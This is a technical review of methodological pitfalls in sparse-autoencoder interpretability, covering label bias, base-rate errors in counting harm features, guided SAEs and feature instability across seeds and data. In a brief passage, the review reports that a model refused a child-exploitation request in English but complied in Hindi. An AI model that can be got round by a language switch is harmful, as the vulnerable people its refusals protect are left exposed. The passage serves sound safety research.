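Latents that distinguish two sets of prompts may also be poor predictors of how the model responds to them. Habibi and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict Llama's likelihood of refusing from the 75 latents. The largest coefficients were almost all negative and belonged to latents that activate on harmful content, so activity on those latents predicted compliance. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the linear model classified 69.6% of held-out cases correctly, barely above the 68.0% from always guessing the more common outcome. It beat guessing by more on harmful prompts alone, classifying 63.9% correctly when refusals made up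 half of the cases.

The subtraction picks up anything that differs between the two sets. Suppose a researcher takes 100 fraud requests and 100 harmless requests from different sources. The phrase "step-by-step guide" appears in 90 of the fraud requests and 5 of the harmless ones. Fraud requests are 60 tokens long and harmless ones 15. The researcher records each latent's highest value in each request, and the SAE includes these four latents:

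- The phrase latent takes the value 4 on "step-by-step guide".
- The comma latent takes the value 6 on commas, and each token in either set has a 2% chance of being a comma.
- The fraud latent takes the value 3 in 80 of the fraud requests and 2 of the harmless ones.
- The banking latent takes the value 2 in 70 of the fraud requests and 10 of the harmless ones.

| Latent | Mean on fraud requests | Mean on harmless requests | Difference | Difference if the harmless requests match in length and phrasing |
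|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Comma | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Fraud | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Banking | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A researcher who keeps the top two latents misses the fraud latent and may well name the phrase latent "instructions for fraud". The comma latent ranks second only because longer requests are more likely to contain a comma. Averaging over tokens would remove the comma latent but leave the phrase latent.

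Ranking latents by how accurately they classify the requests doesn't solve the problem either, because the phrase latent is right 92.5% of the time and the fraud latent 89%. Holding back some examples for testing would not expose the mistake, since new requests from the same two sources would give about the same figures. The researcher needs harmless requests that resemble the fraud requests in everything except fraud, including length, phrasing and how often they mention banks.

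### Broad and narrow labels

The number of features people find for a concept also depends on how finely they divide it. Suppose the fraud requests fall into ten equally common kinds, such as phishing and fake invoices. The SAE has one general latent, with value 2 on every fraud request, and ten specific latents, each with value 3 on a different kind. None of them activates on harmless requests. The next table applies a cut-off of 0.5 to these eleven latents under three labelling schemes.

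| Labels and comparison | Label–latent pairs above the cut-off | Different latents selected |
|---|---|---|
| One label for all fraud, compared with harmless requests | 1 | 1 |
| Ten labels, each compared with harmless requests | 20 | 11 |
| Ten labels, each compared with the other nine kinds of fraud | 10 | 10 |

With a single broad fraud label, a latent specific to one kind of fraud is active on only a tenth of the positive examples, so its mean activation is 0.3, which is below the cut-off. With ten labels, one for each kind of fraud, and harmless negatives, each label selects both its own specific latent and the general fraud latent. If the negatives are instead other kinds of fraud, the general latent is equally active on positives and negatives, so it is not selected.

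If an SAE had only one general fraud latent, comparing examples of each of ten fraud labels with harmless requests would select that same latent every time. A list with one feature per label would then show ten fraud features, all based on one latent. Counting distinct latents avoids this error, but one subject can still have a higher count than another because someone divided it into finer labels.

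Real labels often fit no single latent well. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) used decision trees to find the latent that best separates texts with a label from texts without it. In an ordinary SAE for Llama 3 8B, the best latent for toxicity was 69% accurate. With that latent removed, the next best was about equally accurate, and removing the top five lowered accuracy by only 7 or 8 percentage points. When several latents are about equally accurate, small changes in the labelled examples could determine which one a researcher calls "the toxicity feature".

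Narrower labels hardly helped in this SAE. For 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers, the best single latent was 71% accurate on average. But the SAE kept 2,048 latents active on every token, several times as many as the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, so the result may not apply to sparser SAEs.

### The same unit on different datasets

The idea that a unit's meaning depends on the examples people look at is older than SAEs. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing themes of their BERT neuron mainly to the text collections, which occupy separate regions of the activation space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which of the four collections a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. Nearby sentences also tend to have similar content, so the top ten can share a theme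 unrelated to the direction.

People added some of the patterns too. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction on average, and another found 1.6.

Some meanings did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each collection by a neuron's activation, divided them into five groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed this pattern. Only 1.9% showed it in all four, though that is far more than chance would produce. A researcher with only one collection cannot tell which pairs would hold in the others.

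A collection yields ten top examples for a unit even if nothing in it activates the unit strongly. The activation values can show when this happens. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest values in one collection with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. A latent whose highest value is 8 on chat and 0.3 on Wikipedia should get its name from the chat examples.

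The choice of labelled dataset can also change the names given to neurons in image models. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) named 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network twice, first with labels from ADE20k and then with labels from Pascal, both collections of photographs with labelled objects. The names were very different for 60 neurons. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A neuron could in principle respond to both concepts, but the name from one collection usually scored below the standard threshold on the other. In other cases only the vocabulary changed, such as from "plant" to "potted plant".

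Ramaswamy and colleagues also used each collection to find a direction for each of 32 concepts by separating images that contain the concept from images that don't. Each direction worked well on the collection it came from, but the two directions for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The researchers suspect that differences in the collections' content are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend using labelled data that resembles the model's training data.

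Neither study examined SAE latents, but one latent in the SAE that Habibi and colleagues used is a similar case. It activated on harmful prompts requesting conspiracy theories and invented stories, such as a faked moon landing, and on harmless prompts asking to extract subject lines from company emails. With harmful prompts alone, it would probably have looked like a clean "conspiracy theory" feature. The team gave a language model contrasting examples to name the latents, and two researchers rated the names 0.76 out of 1 on average.

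### Wikipedia articles on Inuit and American topics

A small, preliminary experiment suggests that the language model that names the features can also influence which concepts appear. Its author searched Wikipedia for "inuit" and "american", kept equal numbers of articles, and shortened the American ones until the two sets had almost exactly the same number of characters. For each of two small language models, DistilGPT2 and GPT-Neo-125M, the author then trained three SAEs of equal width: one on the Inuit set, one on the American set and one on both.

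GPT-3.5 Turbo named each latent from the 20 words with the highest mean activation. GPT-4 Turbo then grouped the names under broader headings, and the author counted the latents under each heading. The counts for the combined set tended to fall between those for the separate sets.

The author thought features might add up in the combined SAE if SAEs simply uncovered what the model had learned. They didn't, so the author suggests that SAEs may overfit their training data. But the allocation rule predicts the same result without overfitting, because the combined SAE had no more latents than the others. If a heading has 40 latents in one SAE and 10 in the other, and each half of the combined data gets half the latents, the combined SAE will have about 25 latents for that heading. Repeating the experiment with a combined SAE twice as wide would help separate the two explanations.

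The names used as headings included "inuit" but not "american", although both words appeared in the lists of top words. The author tentatively suggests that the naming model treats American as the default, so it would call a latent for American culture "culture" and one for Inuit culture "inuit".

Differences between the articles could also explain the names. A search for "american" returns pages on many unrelated subjects, whereas pages about the Inuit share a region, a history and a vocabulary. The latents from the American set may have had clearer themes than nationality, in which case "culture" was an accurate name. Replacing "american" with "inuit" in the word lists and running the naming models again would test this. If a list called "culture" became "inuit", that would support the author's explanation.

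The original results cannot settle the matter, because GPT-4 Turbo returned only the count for each heading and not the latents counted under it. The author also reports only one SAE for each model and set of articles, so some of the differences could be due to the random seed.

### Training with labels

Labels can also enter the loss, so that training itself produces a latent for a chosen concept. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, did this for concepts such as toxicity. Their later method, the Guided SAE, reserves one latent for each of C labelled concepts and uses the loss

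L = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² − (1/C) Σⱼ [ yⱼ log fⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − fⱼ) ]

The first term is the reconstruction error relative to the size of the activation. In the second, yⱼ is 1 if the token carries label j and 0 otherwise, and fⱼ is the value, always between 0 and 1, of the latent reserved for that label. With a single concept, a latent at 0.9 on a toxic token adds 0.11 to the loss, while one at 0.1 adds 2.30. The other latents have no labels and are trained only on the reconstruction error.

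The next table compares the most accurate single latent in a Guided SAE and in an ordinary one, using the decision trees described above.

| Concept | Ordinary SAE | Guided SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69% | 78% |
| Shakespearean style | 69% | 89% |
| Private information (average of 24 labels) | 71% | 91% |

The ordinary SAE needed more than 41 latents on average to match one from the Guided SAE. For every concept, the most accurate latent in the Guided SAE was the one reserved for that concept, so there was no need to search for the right latent afterwards.

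Toxicity improved least. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is too complex for one latent and that narrower labels, such as hate speech and profanity, might work better, but they didn't test this. The private information labels are narrower than the toxicity labels, and they also mark individual words rather than whole texts. Marking individual words can't fully explain the difference in results, because Shakespearean style improved more than toxicity and its labels also cover whole texts.

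When a label covers a whole text, every token receives it, so even "the" counts as toxic in a toxic sentence. Härle and colleagues expect such words to average out because they also occur in harmless texts, but this works only if they are equally common in both. In the fraud example, 90 of the 95 requests that contain "step-by-step guide" are fraud requests. If the reserved latent's value depended only on that phrase, a value of about 0.95 would give the lowest loss. The biased examples would then give the latent a misleading direction as well as a misleading name.

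Length causes a similar problem. The fraud requests are four times as long, so they contribute 80% of the tokens. A neutral word that is equally common in both sets would push the latent's score towards 0.8 unless the researcher balanced the tokens.

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train the SAE first without labels, then with them. They tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after fine-tuning it on invented biographies. They reserved one latent for each of six relations, such as a person's birth city or employer. In a middle layer, the correct latent was the most active of the six for 91% of questions with new wording.

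Their loss makes the six reserved latents compete, so it assumes that each question concerns exactly one relation. The Guided SAE treats each label separately and allows several at once. The difference matters for harm categories, because a single request can involve both fraud and hacking.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the latents influence the model's answers. For example, when they added the "university" latent's direction while GPT-2 answered a question about a person's birth date, the model named the person's university instead. These swaps worked in 85% of cases in the main results, though the abstract gives 94.8%. The loss included a term that discourages the unlabelled latents from carrying the same information as the labelled ones. Without this term, the correct latent was still the most active for 69% of newly worded questions, but only 5% of the swaps worked. A latent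 can therefore match its label fairly well but have little control over the model's output.

Training with labels requires people to choose the concepts in advance and label enough examples of each, which Härle and colleagues acknowledge becomes impractical for large numbers of concepts. They also found that some reserved latents activated slightly on related concepts. Adding labels to an SAE that had finished training made its latents more specific but worsened its reconstructions. For private information, loss recovered was 0.90, compared with 0.99 when they used labels from the start.

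Someone who has labels may not need an SAE. In a second task with 20 relations, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on GPT-2's activations, and it identified the relation almost perfectly. Their SAE was better at swapping answers, though. *AxBench* (2025) tested a range of methods on 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each, and reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering models. The concepts came from a list of names for SAE latents, which should have favoured the SAEs, if anything.

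A working labelled latent shows that the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can read. Labels alone don't guarantee a working latent: when Yang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2's first layer, it picked the correct latent no more often than chance on newly worded questions. But they note that the match between latents and concepts in the middle layer comes from the training objective and may not reflect how the model organizes the information. If a team reserves ten latents for ten kinds of fraud and all ten work, the model's activations distinguish those kinds, but the number ten comes from the team's labels.

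## Over-represented harm categories

Researchers who use SAEs for AI safety often sort features by harm category, using labels from collections of harmful prompts. These collections contain far more examples of some harms than of others, so a simple count of features per category can reproduce the imbalance regardless of what the model has learned.

### The imbalance in safety datasets

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measured the imbalance between harm categories across ten earlier datasets of unsafe requests. The datasets' own categories ranged from as broad as "illegal activities" to as narrow as "tax fraud", so the researchers drew up a common list of 44 categories and had GPT-4 sort the requests into them. Hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily over-represented, while self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy were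 under-represented. There were about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud.

For their own benchmark, Xie and colleagues wanted ten requests in each category, or 440 in total. After they removed duplicates and poor-quality requests, many categories had too few left, so they wrote more.

The gaps can be much larger within a single dataset. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 333,963 labelled question–answer pairs based on 16,851 distinct prompts. Annotators marked 55% of the pairs as unsafe and could assign each to several of 14 harm categories. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the number of pairs in each category. The table combines that paper's training and test counts and gives each category's share of the roughly 185,000 unsafe pairs.

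| Category | Labelled pairs | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 88,589 | 48% |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 66,721 | 36% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 32,159 | 17% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 30,100 | 16% |
| Discrimination, stereotypes, injustice | 26,778 | 14% |
| Drugs, weapons, banned substances | 18,577 | 10% |
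| Privacy violation | 16,517 | 9% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 10,214 | 6% |
| Sexually explicit content | 7,617 | 4% |
| Misinformation about ethics, law and safety | 4,243 | 2% |
| Animal abuse | 3,920 | 2% |
| Terrorism, organized crime | 2,735 | 1% |
| Self-harm | 2,256 | 1% |
| Child abuse | 1,840 | 1% |

The violence category has 48 times as many pairs as the child abuse category, partly because its definition also covers incitement and instructions for committing crimes. Ji and colleagues explain that this broad definition is why many pairs carry both the "violence" label and the "non-violent unethical behaviour" label. People wrote many of the prompts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, so each category's share also depends on what those people thought to ask.

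### A study that linked 131 of 134 features to crime

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, looked for SAE features related to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chat model's safety training. They wanted to use these features to filter out harmful prompts. They sampled 500 prompts from each of the Do-Not-Answer, AART and AdvBench datasets and kept only those that drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model under study.

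They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the output of the attention layer in the model's first block, an early stage that mostly captures simple properties of the text. Training used 1.2 million tokens, or about 800 for each of the 1,500 prompts, so it probably went through the same prompts several times. The researchers then selected and categorized the latents in three steps:

1. They discarded latents with a mean activation of 0.005 or less, which left 473.
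2. GPT-4.1 looked at the 100 tokens that activated each latent most strongly. It classed 339 latents as "junk", because they responded mainly to punctuation, function words or stock phrases, and 134 as "rich", because they responded to meaningful words.
3. For each rich latent, the researchers traced the ten strongest tokens back to their prompts. They linked the latent to the harm category of every one of those prompts.

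Of the 134 latents, 131 had links to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", 87 to hate speech and discrimination, 74 to privacy, 70 to misinformation and 34 to mental health. Twenty-seven had links to prompts that fitted none of the categories.

Aswal and Hudelot attribute the 131 to the large number of prompt labels in the illegal category, which they take as a sign of bias in their data. Of their 83 distinct labels, 54 fall under illegal activities, including "ponzi schemes", "air pollution" and "gambling". Hate speech has seven, misinformation four, privacy three and mental health two.

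However, the number of labels can't explain the result by itself, because the researchers merged the labels into categories before counting. Only a category's share of the prompts matters, so 100 fraud prompts count the same whether they carry one label or ten.

For example, in all of one junk latent's top examples, the strongest activation was on the word "here" in a phrase that opened every prompt in the dataset. The latent's top ten prompts could therefore be about anything. In a dataset with many crime prompts, at least one of the ten would probably be about crime, so step 3 would have linked the latent to crime if GPT-4.1 hadn't filtered it out.

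Some rich latents may be only slightly more specific. The top tokens the paper lists for one of them include "implementing", "instructions", "systems" and "techniques". These words could appear in a request for help with almost anything, and every request in this dataset is harmful.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a share s of the prompts belongs to a category, and a latent's ten top prompts have nothing to do with the category. The chance that at least one of the ten belongs to it anyway is

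1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

If 32% of the prompts concern illegal activities, this comes to 98%. Chance alone would then link about 131 of the 134 latents to crime, which is the number the study reported.

The ten strongest tokens may come from fewer than ten prompts, because a latent can activate several times in the same prompt. With only five distinct prompts per latent, the exponent is 5, and the share has to be about 53% to give 131. The next table shows the same calculation for every category in the study.

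| Category | Distinct labels | Latents linked | Share of prompts that gives this count by chance, ten distinct prompts | Same, five distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 54 | 131 | 32% | 53% |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 7 | 87 | 10% | 19% |
| Privacy | 3 | 74 | 8% | 15% |
| Misinformation | 4 | 70 | 7% | 14% |
| Mental health | 2 | 34 | 3% | 6% |
| Uncategorized | 5 | 27 | 2% | 4% |
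| Total | 75 | | 62% | 111% |

The shares in a real dataset must add up to 100%, or slightly less here because the counts leave out three small categories on the label list. With ten distinct prompts per latent, the shares add up to only 62%, so random draws of ten can't explain all six counts together. With between five and six distinct prompts, the shares add up to about 100%, so latents whose activation doesn't depend on harm category could have produced all the counts in the study.

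Latents that respond to particular harms could also have produced the published counts. If a latent prefers one or two categories, its top prompts will cover fewer categories than a random draw, but repeated prompts have the same effect. The counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The paper also doesn't report how many prompts each category contains. Illegal activities account for 65% of the labels, but one label may cover 200 prompts and another only two. Their share of the prompts could plausibly be above 32%, because most of the topics that seem to come from AART concern crimes, as do three of the seven labels used for AdvBench.

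If the share is that high, 131 out of 134 is no evidence that the latents represent crime, though some of them still might. Aswal and Hudelot show one latent whose top examples discuss law enforcement, crime and ways of evading capture. Counting similar latents would require a stricter test than one matching prompt in ten.

The base rate also weakens the paper's conclusion that its rich latents are polysemantic. Aswal and Hudelot took it as a sign of this that every rich latent had links to several categories, about three on average. But a latent that responds only to the word "instructions" would also have top prompts covering several kinds of harm, even though it has a single meaning.

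The filter's results suggest that many of the latents were not specific to harm. One version blocked a prompt whenever any of the 134 latents was unusually active. It blocked 92.8% of 250 harmful prompts, but also 91.2% of 250 harmless ones. The best version required eight latents to be active on the same token, and blocked 78.8% of the harmful prompts and 21.6% of the harmless ones. The researchers had selected the latents using only harmful prompts, so the selection could not show which latents also respond to ordinary requests.

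The same rule would produce a much more lopsided result on BeaverTails. It would link a latent with no preference for any harm to violence 99.9% of the time and to child abuse 9.5% of the time. Across 134 such latents, it would produce about 134 "violence features" and 13 "child abuse features".

### Label shuffling and balanced samples

The formula needs the share of prompts in each category and the number of distinct prompts per latent. Anyone who has the data can skip both and estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the labels:

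1. Count the latents linked to each category.
2. Shuffle the category labels among the prompts, so that each category keeps the same number of prompts but the labels no longer match the content.
3. Count again, leaving each latent's top prompts as they were.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the original count with the range of shuffled counts.

If the shuffled counts for illegal activities mostly fall between 128 and 134, the original count of 131 provides no information about the latents. Shuffling also accounts for repeated prompts, because each latent keeps its own list.

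It is best to shuffle labels within each source dataset. Otherwise, a latent that responds to AdvBench's writing style would seem to be really connected to the harms most common in AdvBench.

Comparing with shuffled labels doesn't help when a rule links nearly every latent to a category. When half the prompts concern crime, the any-of-ten rule gives a count close to 134 for both the real and the shuffled labels, even if many latents do represent crime. A better measure is how many of a latent's ten prompts belong to the category. The table gives the probabilities for a latent that is unrelated to the category and has ten distinct prompts.

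| Category's share of prompts | Top prompts in the category | Probability by chance | Expected number among 134 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 1 | 99.9% | 134 |
| 50% | At least 8 | 5.5% | 7 |
| 50% | All 10 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3% | At least 1 | 26% | 35 |
| 3% | At least 3 | 0.3% | 0.4 |

Three mental health prompts out of ten are therefore much stronger evidence than eight crime prompts out of ten, although the crime latent would look more convincing to someone reading the examples.

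The 339 junk latents allow an even simpler comparison, because GPT-4.1 judged that they respond to punctuation, function words and stock phrases. If the any-of-ten rule also links about 98% of them to illegal activities, the result for the rich latents does not depend on their meaning.

A balanced resample removes the advantage of the large categories. The researcher draws an equal number of prompts from each category, finds each latent's top ten again and recounts. The rule for linking latents to categories is still loose, since with eight categories of equal size, chance alone links 99 of the 134 latents to each one. The smallest category also limits the sample. If it has 30 prompts, the total can't exceed 240. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the results uses more of the prompts in the larger categories.

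Neither method corrects the SAE itself. Aswal and Hudelot used the same prompts to train the SAE and to categorize its latents, so the imbalance could have affected the result at both steps. Under the allocation rule, crime concepts are more likely to get latents if they are common in the dictionary data. Detecting this effect requires a second SAE trained on balanced text. If crime still leads when only the labelling data is balanced, but loses its lead in the second SAE, the dictionary data was responsible.

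### Two later safety dictionaries

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng et al., 2026) avoided most of the base-rate problem by testing latents on matched pairs. Using SAEs trained on the small chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it reported 1,758 safety-related features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror.

For each of about 10,000 queries, a language model wrote a second version that left out the harmful concept and kept everything else as similar as possible. For instance, a description of a shooting game about "terrorist organizations" became one about "enemy forces". A latent passed the filter for a concept if it met two conditions:

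- It activated on more than 20% of the queries that contained the concept.
- Those queries made up more than 75% of all the queries, from both halves of the pairs, on which it activated.

Each query has exactly one counterpart, so a latent unrelated to the concept should score about 50% on the second condition, regardless of how many queries the domain contains. A category therefore no longer gets more latents just because it is large.

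The number of features per domain depends on the researchers' choices. Pornography accounts for 309 of the 1,758 features, or 18%, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for the other three domains. The SAEs were trained on queries and responses about the same four domains, but Weng and colleagues are keeping that data private, so readers can't compare the 18% with pornography's share of the training text. The benchmark used to select latents also has more than 70 categories, and a domain split into more of them gives latents more chances to be selected. Fraud and self-harm are missing from the results because they were not among the four domains.

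SKwra's *Safety Dictionary Top-K*, released in 2026 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, instead mixes harmful prompts with general text. Half of the training data is SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text. The other half is BeaverTails prompts with new replies from the model under study. The release includes SAEs for three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Each SAE has 65,536 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens.

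The general half should preserve latents for common concepts, but the BeaverTails half is still imbalanced across harm categories. Violence labels apply to 27% of all BeaverTails pairs and child abuse labels to 0.6%, or about 13% and 0.3% of the mix. If the one-over-frequency pattern from Claude 3 Sonnet holds and all the latents are alive, a narrow concept needs to occur about once in 65,536 tokens of the mix to have a 50% chance of getting a latent. The table shows how often the concept would have to occur within each category's text to reach that rate.

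| Category | Share of the mix | Frequency needed within the category's text |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 13% | 1 in 8,700 tokens |
| Child abuse | 0.3% | 1 in 180 tokens |

The SAE could therefore make much finer distinctions within violence than within child abuse, even if the model represents both in equal detail. These figures are rough because they exclude harmful text in SlimPajama and don't account for differences in text length between categories. They are also based on labels for the original BeaverTails answers, which SKwra replaced. If the model refused a request, the new pair may contain much less harmful detail than the old one.

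The BeaverTails half also has limited variety. If each half supplies 250 million tokens, this one has about 15,000 tokens for every distinct prompt in the full BeaverTails dataset. The prompts average only 14 words, so nearly all of this text must be model replies, repetition or both. Adding replies gives the SAE more text about each harm but doesn't add situations that the prompts leave out.

### Why feature counts don't measure danger or knowledge

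Even with balanced data, the number of harm features depends on how researchers set up the SAE. Weng and colleagues trained several 20,480-latent SAEs on the same layer of the same model and counted the safety features in each. The table covers the five trained on the output of the layer's MLP, which processes each token separately.

| Latents active per token | Safety features | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
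| 20 | 366 | 0.124 |
| 200 | 1,160 | 0.069 |
| 500 | 775 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.020 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.002 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the number of safety features ranges from 0 to 1,160. The SAE that best preserved the model's predictions had no safety features because it spread the information over so many latents that none passed the filter. The number also depended on the SAE's location. With 200 active latents per token, an SAE on the residual stream (the vector that passes from layer to layer) had 505 safety features, less than half as many as the one on the MLP output.

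A model can also encode information that the expected features don't capture. Weng and colleagues found three latents that respond to the addresses of pornographic websites, then asked the model about 20 such sites. It consistently described OnlyFans as an adult site, yet all three latents were almost inactive. The researchers suggest that the model may rely on other features for this site or associate it only weakly with explicit content.

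The number of harm features is even more weakly connected to how dangerous a model is, because the model may use the same features to recognize a harmful request and to refuse it. Aswal and Hudelot suspect that SAEs can find meaningful jailbreak concepts only in models that have had safety training. If they are right, safety training would increase the number of harm features while making the model less dangerous.

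In one example from Safe-SAIL, a model refused an English request about the sexual exploitation of a child but complied with the same request in Hindi. The activation of one latent for sexual exploitation fell from 0.62 in English to 0 in Hindi, and several related latents weakened. The model's total number of features is the same in both languages, so it could not have predicted the difference. However, a single example can't establish that the weaker latents caused the harmful answer.

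Counts also don't measure how serious a harm is. In BeaverTails, the category "non-violent unethical behaviour" includes pranks and plagiarized essays and has 36 times as many pairs as child abuse. An SAE trained on this data could easily have more features for cheating than for child abuse, even though child abuse is more serious.

To find out which harms models will help with, Xie and colleagues gave more than 50 models ten requests in each of 44 categories and measured how often each model complied in each category. Because every category had the same number of requests, all categories counted equally toward a model's overall score.

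## Whether features recur when the seed, the data or the model changes

The number of harm features in an SAE can change while the model stays the same, so a long list of them is weak evidence about the model. People who call a feature real may mean any of three things:

- It recurs, meaning that another SAE of the same model has it too.
- It depends on what the model learned, meaning that it would be missing if nobody had trained the model.
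- The model uses it, meaning that changing it changes the output in the way its name predicts.

A feature can be called real because it recurs across SAEs, because it reflects something the model learned, or because the model uses it. It can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, a latent for the word "bank" could recur in every SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing about banks. Changing one part of the procedure at a time can test the first two criteria, but only causal tests can show whether the model uses the feature.

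Researchers rarely spell out the argument from readable features to the model's concepts. It has three premises:

1. An SAE has latents that activate rarely and that people can name.
2. Such latents would not appear unless the model had learned the concepts they are named after.
3. Another SAE of the same model would have the same latents.

The first two premises imply that the model has learned the named concepts, but treating the SAE's list as the model's own list requires all three. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) connect that stronger conclusion with the hope of listing every feature in a model and then checking, for example, that the model will never lie.

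Many latents have workable names, though some names are too broad or too narrow. But readable latents may not require the model to have learned concepts, because text has its own structure, and an SAE might find that structure in the activations whether or not the model uses it.

### A new seed

The random seed sets the starting values of the SAE's weights. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so only the starting values differed. Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may not correspond to latent 12 in another.

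The researchers matched features one to one, counting a match only when the encoder and decoder pairings agreed at a similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost never that similar. Ghosh and colleagues later applied the same rule to token budgets.

Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. These figures come from one-to-one matching, but letting each latent match its nearest counterpart gave almost the same result. Comparing more seeds raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each one had no match in any of the other eight.

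Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and using its name to predict which passages would activate it gave a score of 0.865 (guessing gives 0.5). The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these abbreviations.

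Overlap fell with more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. It also depended on the SAE's design. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared five designs on GPT-2. For each latent, they measured how often other seeds produced a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The table shows SAEs with 16,384 latents and similar sparsity. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct activations at several values of k.

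| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least well. Its worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain its stability. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 both explained about 86% of the variance, yet 76% of the ReLU latents recurred in nearly every run, compared with 62% of the TopK latents. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the hard cut-off in TopK gives training more places to get stuck.

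### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

A latent that doesn't recur may still describe something every SAE captures. Suppose the model represents a group of related concepts in a plane, a two-dimensional region of activation space. One SAE might cover the plane with latents pointing north, east, south and west, and another with latents pointing halfway between those directions. At a cut-off of 0.8, no latent in one SAE would match any in the other, even though both sets cover the same plane.

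Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They placed 20 of 100 true directions in a single plane and spread the other 80 over all 32 dimensions. The latents for the 80 spread-out directions recurred with almost every seed, while those for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

They ran this test to explain a pattern they had found across 96 GPT-2 SAEs that differed only in their seed. The unstable latents spanned a smaller region than the stable ones, and the region found with one seed fitted the unstable latents from another almost as well as their own region did. Ghosh and colleagues offer this as a way to reconcile two earlier findings: that different seeds give different latents, and that the spaces these latents span are similar even across language models.

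However, by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, so we can learn little from its recurrence about which concepts it contains. They also note that the artificial example shows how instability could arise but doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

Unstable latents also matter less to reconstruction. Removing a set of unstable latents reduced the variance explained less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, although stable latents activated only about 2.4 times as often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. A fraud latent that activates on a fragment of one word is therefore less likely to recur than one that activates on a whole kind of request.

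A feature that recurs across seeds may still be an artefact of the data, such as the merged latent for fraud and banking, because every seed trains on the same text.

### New training text

Changing an SAE's training data can affect its features more than changing the seed. The online post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, matching each latent in one SAE to the latent in another with the most similar decoder direction. The table covers TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents. TinyStories is a collection of synthetic children's stories, and the other three datasets are mostly or entirely web text.

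| What differs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Seed only, both trained on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed only, both trained on TinyStories | 56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

Even SAEs trained on two general collections, the Pile and RedPajama, had about half as many matching features as SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds. The author lists the same seed for the Pile and RedPajama SAEs, so different starting values can't explain the gap. The matching wasn't one-to-one, which the author acknowledges could inflate all the percentages. The experiment also covers only one small model.

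Under the allocation rule, SAEs trained on different datasets would share few features even if every latent stood for a concept the model has learned. Each SAE uses its limited latents for the concepts common in its own data, so one trained on children's stories would capture different concepts from one trained on web pages. A low match rate therefore doesn't show that the features describe only the text. To test between these two explanations, a researcher could check whether concepts common in both datasets have matching latents.

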